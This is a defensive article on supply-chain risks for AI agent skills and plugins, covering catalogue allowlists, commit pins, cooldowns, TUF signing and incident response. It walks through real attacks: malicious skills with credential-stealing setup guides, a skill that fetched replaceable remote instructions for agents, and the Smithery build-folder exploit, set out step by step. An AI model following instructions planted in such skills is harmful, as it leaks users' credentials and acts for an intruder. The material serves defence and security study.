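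Stronger logins would have made the axios attack harder, but attackers have also published malicious packages without stealing a password. TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, had two-factor login for all its maintainers, trusted publishing, and signed provenance for every release. Endor Labs, a software security company, reports that an attacker pushed a commit to a copy of TanStack's repository and used it to obtain a genuine short-lived publishing credential. The malicious TanStack versions had valid provenance, and the malware, a self-spreading worm, reached more than 160 npm packages.

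Something similar happened to Red Hat's npm packages. Proulx (2026) explains that npm's trusted publishing checked the filename of the build workflow but accepted it from any branch of the repository, so the attacker used a throwaway branch instead of the protected main branch. The provenance correctly recorded the throwaway branch, but nobody looked at it. A company that had approved TanStack or Red Hat because of these safeguards would still have seen every check pass.

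None of these cases involved skills. The closest case that did involve them is a campaign that the company AIR Security reported and ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarised. From July 2026, an attacker published Windows malware in fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills. In November the attacker also used a stolen GitHub token to add the same malware to 20 genuine repositories belonging to one developer, including one with 3,300 stars. Those 20 seem to have been ordinary software projects, but an attacker could use the same kind of token to edit a SKILL.md just as easily.

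GitHub or the attacker has since deleted the original fake account, but the campaign continued. On 26 November, AIR still counted 487 public repositories with the malware, and 413 of them were forks, which are copies under other people's accounts.

### An abandoned name

Sometimes an attacker can take over an approved address just by registering an account name that its owner gave up. Suppose Paperworks renames its GitHub account to `paperworks-labs`. GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so existing links keep working, but the name `paperworks` becomes available. If a stranger registers that name and creates a repository named `plugins`, the old address leads to the stranger's files.

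The redirect keeps Acme's entry for `paperworks/plugins` working after the rename, so the problem is easy to miss and nobody has a reason to edit the entry. The entry still works when the stranger takes over the name. The wildcard `paperworks/*` would be worse, because it would also admit every other repository the stranger creates. Claude Code checks the address before it contacts GitHub, so the check can't detect that the account has a new owner.

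Once a repository has had enough downloads, GitHub retires its name so that nobody else can use it after the repository is renamed. Less popular repositories don't have this protection, and many skills come from them.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, looked for skills that an attacker could take over this way. They collected 238,180 unique skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, another registry called SkillsDirectory, and GitHub itself. They found 121 skills whose listings led to seven repositories with names open to takeover:

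| Registry | Exposed skills | Repositories open to takeover | Most stars on one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | 77 | 5 | 48 |
| SkillsDirectory | 44 | 2 | 159 |

Both registries mostly send users to GitHub for the files. ClawHub stores and serves the files itself, so renaming a GitHub account doesn't change what its users download.

The researchers tested this without hijacking anything. They registered each abandoned username and entered the old repository's name on GitHub to see whether GitHub would allow it, but they stopped before creating the repository, so the redirects kept working. They still hold those usernames so that attackers can't register them, and they have told the registries about the problem.

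The 121 skills make up only about one in 2,000 of the collection, and few people used them. On skills.sh, the median exposed skill had 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. The researchers had to register each account by hand, so they tested only repositories with at least five stars. Less popular repositories are less likely to have a retired name, so the true number of exposed skills is probably higher. That number also changes whenever somebody renames or deletes an account. The study found that 3,991 repositories used by skills.sh had already disappeared, though an attacker couldn't necessarily claim all their names.

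npm had a related flaw, this time with packages. Its trusted publishing identified a repository by name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent ID that a new owner wouldn't have. Adebayo reports that this left more than 1,500 packages open to attackers, who wouldn't have needed to steal any login. The packages had over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub, which runs npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Claude Code's allowlist entries also use names, with no field for a permanent ID.

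A name takeover puts new users at risk, along with anyone whose updates still come from the old address. People who have switched to the new address are safe, as are those who already have the skill and never update it.

### The catalogue

An intruder who can edit a catalogue can replace a listed skill without breaching its publisher. In Acme's catalogue, they could change the address for `pdf-tools` from Paperworks' repository to their own. The allowlist wouldn't stop this, and the change could reach every developer who has `pdf-tools` or installs it later. Paperworks' files would remain clean, and Paperworks would have no way to notice.

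An attacker may also persuade a catalogue's maintainers to add a skill and then change what the skill does. AIR Security tested this in June 2026, as *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes. The company wrote a harmless-looking skill that sent the agent to a web address for further instructions. It got the skill into popular marketplaces, in part through a pull request, which is a proposed change that a repository's maintainers can accept. It then advertised the skill and replaced the text at the web address.

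This test did involve a skill, but AIR didn't break into any catalogue. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill had passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. Only the web page changed afterwards, so scanning the skill's files again would have found nothing new. Everyone who had installed the skill was exposed, whichever marketplace they got it from.

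AIR, which sells security products, says the skill reached 26,000 agents. AIR supplied that number itself, so it deserves some caution. The method is better supported because Hoppe traced the pull request, the maintainers' review and the skill file on GitHub.

### The registry's servers and keys

A registry that stores everything itself avoids the problem of abandoned GitHub names, but an intruder who gets into its servers may be able to change everyone's files at once. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian showed how little effort it took to break into Smithery, a registry that also runs MCP servers for their authors. The case involved MCP servers, not skills.

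An author gave Smithery a GitHub repository, and Smithery built the server from it on one of its own machines. A configuration file in the repository specified which folder to use for the build. Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the repository, so the researchers could get much further than they should have:

1. They set the folder to `..`, which means the one above. On Smithery's machine, that was the home directory of the account that ran the builds.
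2. Their build instructions copied that directory and sent a list of its files to an outside address. One was a settings file that can contain logins.
3. A second build sent them the contents of that file, which included a token for Fly.io, the company that hosted Smithery's servers.
4. Smithery needed the token only for storing server images, but it also gave control over the running machines. With it, the researchers could list 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers, and run commands on them with full administrator rights.
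5. On one server they recorded the incoming traffic and saw a customer's API key.

A real attacker could have collected keys from thousands of customers this way, and could also have added instructions for the model to the servers' replies. Claude Code can now load skills from MCP servers, so an attacker with the same access today might be able to rewrite those skills. An allowlist entry for one of these servers would have matched throughout, because the server's web address never changed.

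GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token on 14 June and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. If someone had, replacing Smithery's token wouldn't have been enough, because each customer would also have had to replace their own keys.

The ClawHub registry's own servers also had a flaw, which let anyone raise a skill's download count. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* reports that the company's test skill ran 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and at several public companies. This flaw was less serious than Smithery's because it didn't let an attacker change other publishers' skills.

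A private registry can have similar flaws. If an intruder gets into Acme's registry, only Acme is exposed, but every developer there may be using it.

### When the publisher was malicious from the start

A publisher can also build trust with clean files and then replace them with malicious ones, without any breach. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real campaign of this kind on skills.sh in July 2026, which imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

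The attacker didn't break into Paperclip's GitHub account, `paperclipai`. They created a similar one, `getpaperclipai`, and copied the whole project into it, including its skills. The skills then changed as follows:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker created the look-alike account and copied the project |
| 5 July | The skills began to show installs on skills.sh, with their text still identical to the originals |
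| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker added a malicious setup guide to seven folders, and the skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list |
| 2 August | Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills after Zenity reported them |

The skills changed after people had started to install them, though they had been clean for only six days. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which the agent opened only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. That command downloaded a program that searched more than 100 places for SSH keys, cloud logins and other credentials, and sent what it found to the attacker.

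According to Zenity Labs, the 1.7 million downloads reported in headlines about the campaign are the total installs across all the skills in the family. A person who installs six skills is counted six times, and reinstalling them adds to the total. Several of the skills each showed close to 300,000 installs, which would fit people installing the whole set together. Nobody knows how many people were affected. Most of the installs probably came after the skills became malicious, because on 11 July the trending list showed only 46,600 installs for the six skills on it.

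Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the reported skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. They couldn't remove copies that users had already installed, so users have to delete those themselves, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* points out. Zenity warns that copies may also remain in other repositories and aggregators.

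The same attacker published two packages on PyPI, and defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills were up for three weeks. Over the years, PyPI has attracted people and tools that look for malware in new packages, and skills.sh evidently had fewer of them in July.

An allowlist that named `paperclipai/paperclip` would have blocked the look-alike, `getpaperclipai/paperclip`. The hardest case is one in which an administrator found the look-alike on 5 July, read its skills, saw nothing wrong and approved the address. Six days later, the allowlist would have treated the malicious version as approved.

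### How the risk grows with the list

Every source on an allowlist adds some chance of a breach. Suppose each has a 2% chance per year, and the breaches are independent, which means that one doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance that a given source gets through the year safely is 0.98. The chance that all ten do is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

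```
1 - 0.98^10 = about 0.18, or 18%
```

| Sources | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 55% |

The 2% is an assumption for the example. The real figure surely varies a lot between sources such as Google and a student with one popular repository. It is also hard to estimate for skills, because the attackers behind ClawHavoc and the Paperclip skills used their own accounts rather than breached ones.

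One allowlist entry can cover several sources. Acme's catalogue is a single entry, but its five plugins come from five different places, so Acme should count all five in this calculation. That puts its yearly risk closer to 10% than to 2%.

Independence is the weaker assumption. If all ten sources are on GitHub, a serious breach of GitHub could affect every one of them. The same is true if they all publish through npm, or if one person maintains several. To see what this does, keep each source's risk at 2% but let some or all of it come from the shared host:

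| Where the 2% comes from | At least one source breached | All ten breached |
|---|---|---|
| Each source separately | 18% | Practically zero |
| Half from the shared host | 11% | 1% |
| Entirely from the shared host | 2% | 2% |

Sharing a host makes a year without any breach more likely. The average is 0.2 breached sources a year in all three rows, but with a shared host the breaches happen together, and a company can cope with one bad plugin far more easily than with ten at once. If the sources share a host, the 18% therefore overstates the chance of any breach in a year, and it doesn't measure how bad the breaches could be.

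Attackers also use stolen logins to spread a breach from one source to another. Akamai, which sells internet security services, traces a chain from March 2026 in which the group TeamPCP used a token stolen from Trivy, a security scanner, and then used other stolen logins to put malware in LiteLLM, a Python library for working with language models. Telnyx's Python package was the next reported victim. Trend Micro describes another chain, in which attackers poisoned a code scanner named KICS on several distribution channels, including Docker Hub and GitHub Actions, and then used stolen npm tokens to hijack the command-line tool of Bitwarden, a password manager. All of these were packages and developer tools, not skills.

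When a breach spreads between sources on a company's list, it raises the number of sources breached but not the chance of at least one breach, since one has already happened. Spread from outside the list raises the 2% itself. The KICS case also shows that a company could approve the same project on three channels, count it as three sources, and lose all three to one attacker.

### What the allowlist still prevents

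Even with these ways around it, an allowlist makes an attacker's job much harder. Without one, anyone who can open an account and write a convincing description can reach the company's agents. If the list has ten exact addresses, an attacker has to take over one of them or something it depends on. A list that named only established publishers' repositories would have blocked the known ClawHavoc uploads and the fake Paperclip skills.

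An allowlist also leaves far fewer publishers to watch. Holzbauer and colleagues counted 7,950 skill owners on skills.sh. If each had the same 2% chance, about 160 of them would be breached each year. Most of those breaches wouldn't affect Acme, because its developers use only a few of the skills, but without an allowlist Acme might not know which skills they use. With ten approved sources, Acme should expect a breach about once every five years. One person can follow security announcements from ten publishers and keep a contact for each, which nobody could do for 7,950.

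A drawback of short lists is that companies tend to approve the same few well-known sources, such as a vendor's official catalogue, which makes those sources more valuable to attackers. A well-known source may have better security than an obscure one, but it probably also faces more capable attackers, so its fame isn't a reason to treat its risk as zero.

The calculation is most useful when someone asks to add another source. An eleventh source would raise Acme's yearly chance of at least one breach by about 1.6 percentage points, if breaches are independent. That added risk is reasonable for a catalogue that developers use every day, but not for one that somebody needed only once.

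## What limits the damage of a breach?

A breach of an approved source does the most damage when every machine installs the newest files as soon as they appear. A company can limit the damage by specifying exactly which files it accepts, waiting before it accepts new ones, or installing from a copy that the intruder can't reach. Each of these measures fails against some breaches, and none undoes what a harmful skill has already done.

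### A harmful change that lasts three days

Suppose Acme's catalogue lists Paperworks' plugin `pdf-tools`. On day 0, an intruder with a stolen Paperworks login publishes a harmful change to the plugin. Paperworks notices and removes the change on day 3. The intruder never gets into Acme's catalogue.

| What Acme relies on | What reaches its users |
|---|---|
| Automatic updates | The harmful version, on every machine that updates during the three days |
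| A tag, such as `v1.4.0` | The reviewed version, unless the intruder also moves the tag |
| A commit pin | The reviewed version, including for new users |
| A SHA-256 digest of Paperworks' zip file | The reviewed version for existing users; if the intruder replaces the zip, new installations fail |
| A seven-day cooldown | An older version, because the harmful one is gone before it is a week old |
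| A reviewed private copy | The reviewed version, unless a reviewer approves the harmful one by mistake |

Anthropic leaves automatic updates off by default for third-party catalogues, so the first row applies only if Acme turns them on. Otherwise, the change reaches only people who install or update `pdf-tools` by hand during the three days.

Paperworks's fix may also fail to reach some users, because Claude Code updates a plugin with a `version` field only when that field changes. If the intruder leaves the version at 1.4.0 and Paperworks restores the clean files under the same number, anyone who installed the plugin in between keeps the harmful copy until Paperworks raises the number. This doesn't happen if the plugin has no `version` field, because Claude Code uses the commit as the version.

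A commit pin goes in the plugin's catalogue entry:

```json
{
  "name": "pdf-tools",
  "source": {
    "source": "github",
    "repo": "paperworks/pdf-tools",
    "ref": "v1.4.0",
    "sha": "3f9c1e7a5b2d4860c7e1f3a95d8b6024e9a7c1d3"
  }
}
```

Git calculates a commit's ID from the files and the history behind them, so an intruder can't practically put different files under the same ID. When an entry has both fields, Claude Code follows the `sha`. According to Anthropic, installation from GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket works even if someone has deleted the tag, as long as the commit is still reachable in the repository. AWS CodeCommit also needs the tag to exist. The pin fails if somebody at Acme moves it to the newest commit on day 1, and it doesn't cover web pages that the skill reads later.

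A digest is a stricter check on a file, but it's less convenient. Claude Code compares each downloaded zip with the `sha256` value in the catalogue and refuses to install it if they don't match. If the intruder has overwritten the zip, nobody can install the plugin until Paperworks restores the old file or Acme finds another copy. A commit pin usually avoids this interruption because Git keeps old commits.

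The cooldown works only if somebody finds the problem within the week. It would have outlasted the axios breach, which lasted about three hours, but not the fake Paperclip skills, which stayed malicious for three weeks. Scanners and researchers examine new versions without waiting, and some users always install early. If everyone waited and nobody looked, a cooldown would only delay the infection until day 7.

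Claude Code's catalogue format has no cooldown field, so Acme would have to apply the delay when it changes a pin. A script could propose only commits that Acme first saw at least seven days ago. It shouldn't use the date in the commit, because the author can set it to anything.

Acme could also release new versions to a small group first. Anthropic describes release channels, in which one group's catalogue uses the newest version of a plugin and everyone else's uses an older one. Acme can assign the groups through device policies or a gateway, but not through the web console, where a policy applies to the whole organisation. The early group takes most of the risk, so its machines shouldn't hold valuable credentials.

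A private copy, unlike one that updates automatically, can stay harmful after the publisher has fixed the original. If Acme's reviewer misses the problem and copies the harmful version on day 1, Paperworks' repair on day 3 doesn't change Acme's copy.

### Signatures and public logs

If Paperworks signs each release with a key that it keeps away from GitHub, an intruder who has only the GitHub login can't sign the harmful version, and a loader that requires Paperworks' signature will refuse it. If the intruder took the login from a laptop that also held the key, they could sign the harmful version and the loader would accept it. Signing also doesn't help if Paperworks' own release process includes the harmful code in a release and signs it.

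A signature is less strict than a pin because it covers every future release from the same publisher. Acme gets fixes without approving each one, but it also gets whatever else carries the signature. By itself, a signature doesn't stop a server from offering an old signed version with a known flaw, or from sending one customer different files from everyone else.

A public append-only log makes the second trick much harder. The best-known example for software packages is the checksum database for Go, a programming language. It works roughly like this:

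1. When somebody first asks about a new version of a package, the database downloads it, computes its digest and adds the digest to the end of the log.
2. A developer's Go tool downloads the package, computes the digest itself and compares the two.
3. The tool also checks a short mathematical proof that the entry is in the log, and another that today's log still contains everything from the log it saw last time.

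The operator can't rewrite an old entry unnoticed, because tools that saw the earlier log would detect the change. If our intruder replaced the files of version 1.4.0 in a system like this, every tool that checked the log would refuse them. If they published a new version 1.4.1, the log would record it like any other release and users would get it. The record would still help afterwards by showing exactly which files had that version number. It could also alert Paperworks to a release the company didn't make, provided that somebody there watches the log.

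### If the intruder gets into the catalogue

Now suppose Paperworks is safe, but the intruder can edit Acme's catalogue from day 0 to day 3. They point the `pdf-tools` entry to their own repository and pin it to one of their own commits. If the entry uses a zip file, they replace both its address and its digest, so the new file passes Claude Code's digest check.

| What Acme relies on | What reaches its users |
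|---|---|
| Automatic updates | The intruder's plugin |
| A tag on the catalogue's repository | The reviewed plugin, unless the intruder moves the tag |
| A commit pin or digest in the catalogue | The intruder's plugin |
| A cooldown in the script that updates the catalogue | The intruder's plugin, because they edit the file without using the script |
| A cooldown on a separate package server | The reviewed plugin, if machines can't download from anywhere else |
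| A private copy in the catalogue's repository | The intruder's plugin |
| A pin or copy that the catalogue's editors can't change | The reviewed plugin |

Claude Code can't pin the catalogue itself to a commit. Users can set a `ref` for a catalogue's source but not a `sha`, although they can set both for a plugin's source. The strictest reference available for a catalogue is therefore a tag, which an intruder with enough access to the repository can move to a different commit.

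So the trusted value has to be somewhere that an editor of the catalogue can't write. A read-only seed directory on each machine is one such place. Another is the company's managed settings, which can contain a small catalogue directly, with no repository behind it:

```json
{
  "extraKnownMarketplaces": {
    "acme-pinned": {
      "source": {
        "source": "settings",
        "name": "acme-pinned",
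        "plugins": [
          { "name": "pdf-tools",
            "source": {
              "source": "github",
              "repo": "paperworks/pdf-tools",
              "sha": "3f9c1e7a5b2d4860c7e1f3a95d8b6024e9a7c1d3"
            } }
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

These entries seem to use the same format as a hosted catalogue, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly say that they accept a commit pin. Acme can test this by pinning an old commit and seeing which version is installed. It should also check that its allowlist permits the inline catalogue. With this setup, every plugin update requires a change to company policy, which is tedious. But Acme isn't trusting anyone new, because whoever can edit that policy could already change the allowlist.

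### The Update Framework

Acme could also require two people to approve each change to its catalogue. But GitHub would enforce that rule, so an intruder with an administrator's login could turn it off. The Update Framework (TUF) has each user's machine check the approvals instead. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues designed TUF to keep updates safe even after an intruder has stolen some of the signing keys (*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, 2010). One of their examples was a breach at Red Hat in August 2008, in which an attacker got malicious versions of the remote-login program OpenSSH signed with Red Hat's key. Red Hat had no secure way to tell users' machines to stop trusting those files.

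TUF divides the work between four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | How to keep the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Offline, and rarely used |
| Targets | The size and digest of each available file | Several separate keys |
| Release (later renamed snapshot) | The current version of each signed list | One key is usually enough |
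| Timestamp | Which release list is newest | One key on a server that signs automatically |

To look for an update, a machine downloads the timestamp list, then the release list if it has changed, then the targets list, and finally the file. It accepts a list only if enough of the right keys have signed it, it hasn't expired, and it isn't older than the machine's previous copy. That last check stops an intruder from bringing back an old version with a known flaw.

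Expiry dates protect against a freeze attack, in which an intruder hides new versions by repeating an old response. The timestamp list might be valid for only a day or two. If the machine keeps receiving the same one, the list expires and the machine can report a problem. An intruder who can change the machine's clock may be able to avoid detection.

#### A two-of-three example

Suppose three Acme employees each hold one targets key, and two of them must sign any change to the catalogue. A thief with only one key can't approve a change. If an employee loses a key, the other two can still publish, and the root role can sign a new key list that replaces the lost key.

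If each key has a 2% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is:

```
3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = about 0.0012, or 0.12%
```

With a single key it would be 2%. This calculation fails if all three keys are on the same laptop, because one theft would take them all. Samuel and colleagues warn that small organisations are likely to store keys together.

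The damage from stolen keys depends on the role, assuming the thief can also answer the machine's requests:

| Roles whose keys the intruder controls | What the intruder can do |
|---|---|
| Targets only | Nothing yet |
| Timestamp only | Hide updates until one of the other lists expires |
| Timestamp and release | Also combine files that were never current together |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Install malicious files |
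| Root | Everything, with no reliable way to replace the keys remotely |

The timestamp and release keys are often on an online server, so protection depends mostly on the targets keys. In Acme's catalogue breach, the intruder could alter the files on the server but couldn't sign a new targets list. TUF's design assumes that a project's own development process is secure, so it wouldn't stop the breach at Paperworks if Paperworks' staff signed the harmful change without noticing it.

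#### TUF and skill registries

It is unclear whether any skill registry uses TUF. ClawHub had no code signing in its early months, and skills.sh mostly sends users to GitHub for the files.

The design can work for a registry with many authors who don't trust each other. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for PyPI, then a registry of about 8,000 Python libraries, in which each developer's key could sign only that developer's own libraries. The release list took up 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, and changed with every new version. If its size grew in proportion, a list for ClawHub's 68,096 skills would be about 13 MB, or 4 MB compressed. That is a lot to download repeatedly, although sending only the changes would help.

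*Diplomat* (2016) describes a related design for delegating signing responsibilities in community registries. Based on an analysis of requests to PyPI, it estimates that the design could protect over 99% of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI undetected for a month. It also reports that Docker uses the design in production.

### SkillFortify's lockfile and trust score

SkillFortify, an open-source tool, applies some of these ideas to skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the tool's lockfile, `skill-lock.json`, which records the exact version and SHA-256 digest of every installed skill, including the skills that other skills need. Before installing a skill, the installer computes the digest again and refuses the skill if the two don't match. The tool can also rule out any version that needs more access than the company's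 policy allows.

In the day-0 case, a lockfile from before the breach protects Acme whether the intruder is in Paperworks' repository or in the catalogue, as long as the intruder can't edit the lockfile. A lockfile generated on day 1 would record the harmful version as the correct one.

SkillFortify also gives each skill a trust score between 0 and 1. It combines four signals, also between 0 and 1:

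```
score = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour
      + 0.2 × community  + 0.2 × history
```

Provenance covers who published the skill and whether they signed it. Behaviour is the result of SkillFortify's own scan. Community covers things like usage and reviews, and history covers past security problems. The tool multiplies the resulting score by the lowest score among the skill's dependencies. The score then falls by about 1% for each day without an update, so it halves in roughly 69 days.

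Suppose `pdf-tools` scores 0.5 for provenance, 1 for behaviour, 0.8 for community and 1 for history, which gives it a score of 0.81. If it depends on a skill that scores 0.6, its effective score is 0.81 × 0.6, or about 0.49. SkillFortify labels scores from 0.25 up to 0.5 "signed", from 0.5 up to 0.75 "community verified", and from 0.75 "formally verified", so `pdf-tools` is "signed". After 69 days without an update, its effective score falls to 0.24 and its label changes to "unsigned", even though its signature hasn't changed. An anonymous, unsigned skill that scores 1 for behaviour, community and history would score 0.7 overall and be labelled "community verified".

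The score would also be a poor defence against our breach. A respected publisher's plugin could have full marks for provenance, community and history when the intruder publishes the harmful version. Even if the scan then found critical problems and set behaviour to 0, the plugin would still score 0.7, enough to pass a policy that required "community verified". Publishing an update also resets the score's daily decline, so an intruder who took over a neglected plugin would raise its score. Acme should block any skill with a serious scan finding, whatever its total score.

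Bhardwaj tested the scanner on 540 artificial skills. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. It missed all eight cases of dependency confusion and four of the eight skills with deceptively similar names. Nobody can recognise either kind of attack from one skill's contents alone. The harmless skills were unusually easy to classify because the program that generated them left out anything suspicious, whereas many real skills use the network or run commands for good reasons.

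The lockfile and the score had simpler tests. For each of ten configurations, SkillFortify produced the same lockfile on every run. In 200 calculations, new positive evidence never lowered a score, but the formula already guarantees that. Neither test shows whether skills with higher scores are safer. The current version also relies on local signals, so it can't yet make much use of downloads or reviews.

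SkillFortify doesn't sign skills when authors publish them. Its lockfile has space for signatures, but Bhardwaj leaves a signing protocol and a public log to a later version. The digest therefore shows that a skill hasn't changed since somebody made the lockfile, but not who published it.

### Later designs for signed skills

Researchers have since proposed several ways to sign skills. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) starts with a list of trusted signers, each with a limit on how sensitive a skill they may approve. The agent program locks the list before it reads anything from outside, so a malicious skill can't add its author's key. It then checks each skill's manifest and refuses to load the skill if any check fails. The set of loaded skills stays fixed for the session. Locking the signer list also prevents removals, so if someone steals a signer's key, the company has to restart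 running agents to make them stop trusting it.

In the scheme from *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), the publisher supplements the signature with evidence from three kinds of automated analysis. A signed file ties this evidence to the skill's manifest by digest. The agent program can recheck the evidence before it loads the skill, so it has to trust the publisher less.

*InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, treats each skill as a signed credential and checks the distributor's signature at installation. It presents this as protection against attacks like ClawHavoc. That seems optimistic, because the ClawHavoc attackers published under their own accounts and could have signed their own skills. The check would have stopped them only if users accepted signatures from a limited set of distributors or required an endorsement from someone they trusted.

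*OpenAgenet* (2026) describes a design for registering and finding agents and their skills. In its tests, the same registry information includes both a package's download address and its digest. If an intruder can rewrite that information and the digest isn't pinned anywhere else, this has the same weakness as a digest in Acme's catalogue.

### Withdrawing a bad skill

As with the fake Paperclip skills, removing a skill from a registry leaves the installed copies in place, because an agent can use a skill it already has without contacting the registry. Acme therefore has to find and disable those copies itself.

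An inventory makes this much faster. It should record which machines have each skill, the exact digest or commit, and when it arrived. SkillFortify can produce an inventory in CycloneDX, a standard format that existing security tools can read. The inventory includes each skill's dependencies and permissions, so a company can also find skills that depend on the bad one. Without an inventory, Acme can look in `~/.claude/plugins/cache` on each machine, where Claude Code keeps installed plugins in folders by catalogue, plugin and version. The intruder may have reused a version number, so Acme should compare the files themselves.

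If Acme learns of the breach on day 3, a sensible order would be:

1. **Disable the plugin.** The administrator turns off `pdf-tools@acme-tools` through `enabledPlugins` in managed settings. According to Anthropic, this also hides the plugin from the catalogue. Developers should close any open sessions, because the skill's text may still be in the conversation.
2. **Find the affected machines.** Any machine that had the harmful version counts, even if it was there for only a minute.
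3. **Clean or rebuild them.** Turning off the skill doesn't remove a program that it installed or undo changes it made to other files.
4. **Replace credentials.** From a clean machine, staff cancel every login, key and token that the agent could read, and issue new ones. If they do this on an infected machine, the intruder may simply steal the new ones.
5. **Check for misuse.** Acme looks through its logs for any use of the old credentials since day 0.

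If the catalogue's maintainer also marks the plugin as removed under `renames`, Claude Code 2.1.193 or later removes the plugin from the settings it can edit and shows a notice when the user next starts a session. Claude Code can't edit managed settings, so an administrator has to remove the plugin from those.

Removing a whole catalogue is more drastic, because once a user has removed it from every settings scope, Claude Code also uninstalls the plugins they installed from it. That may be sensible if the catalogue itself was breached, but the user loses the good plugins too.

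### The cost of waiting for fixes

Pins and cooldowns delay good updates as well as bad ones. Suppose each of Acme's ten plugins gets one serious security fix a year. If Acme moves its pins once a month, each fix is delayed by about 15 days on average, so the plugins spend a total of about 150 days a year with known flaws. A seven-day cooldown followed by prompt updates would reduce this to 70 days, and automatic updates would bring it close to zero.

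By comparison, if each plugin has a 2% yearly chance of a breach, Acme should expect one about every five years. Which risk is greater depends on how easily an attacker could exploit the known flaws. A confusing instruction in a text-only skill is usually hard to exploit, so keeping the skill pinned for a long time adds little risk. A flaw in an MCP server, or in a program that opens files from strangers, could be serious within hours.

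For most companies, a good default is probably a commit pin with a cooldown of about a week and a faster route for urgent fixes. A person should read the changes before they take the faster route, since an intruder could otherwise call the harmful version an urgent security fix and skip the wait.

Samuel and colleagues count an attack as successful if an intruder keeps an outdated version on a user's machine. A forgotten pin has much the same effect without an intruder. Acme could give every pin an expiry date, after which somebody has to renew it or move to a newer version.

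### What limited permissions still protect

If every earlier defence fails and the harmful skill loads, the remaining protection comes from what the agent is allowed to do. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that skills run with the agent's full credentials, so the way to restrict a skill is generally to restrict the agent. Here is what some common limits would do against the harmful version of `pdf-tools`:

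| Limit on the agent | What it prevents | What the skill can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Network access only to listed domains | Uploading forms to the intruder's own server | Send them through a permitted site, such as GitHub |
| Access only to the project's folder | Reading SSH keys in the home directory | Read and change the project's files |
| Short-lived credentials for one system | Using a stolen login next week, or on other systems | Misuse that system until the credential expires |
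| A person's approval for each email or payment | Sending one without anyone seeing it | Give the person a misleading reason to approve it |
| A temporary container that Acme deletes after the task | Leaving a program behind on the laptop | Put harmful changes in the files that Acme keeps |

These limits have to be set where the skill can't change them, such as in the operating system or managed settings. They also work better when they apply to the whole session rather than to one skill at a time, because once the harmful text is in the model's context, the model might follow it while using a different skill or an ordinary tool.

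Permissions can't prevent harm that looks like the skill's normal work. A PDF skill has to be able to fill in forms, so a harmful version could put the intruder's bank account number on an invoice without using the network or reading any passwords. Only someone who checks the finished invoice would catch that. But if an agent only fills in forms, Acme can at least keep its cloud logins and source code off the agent's machine.
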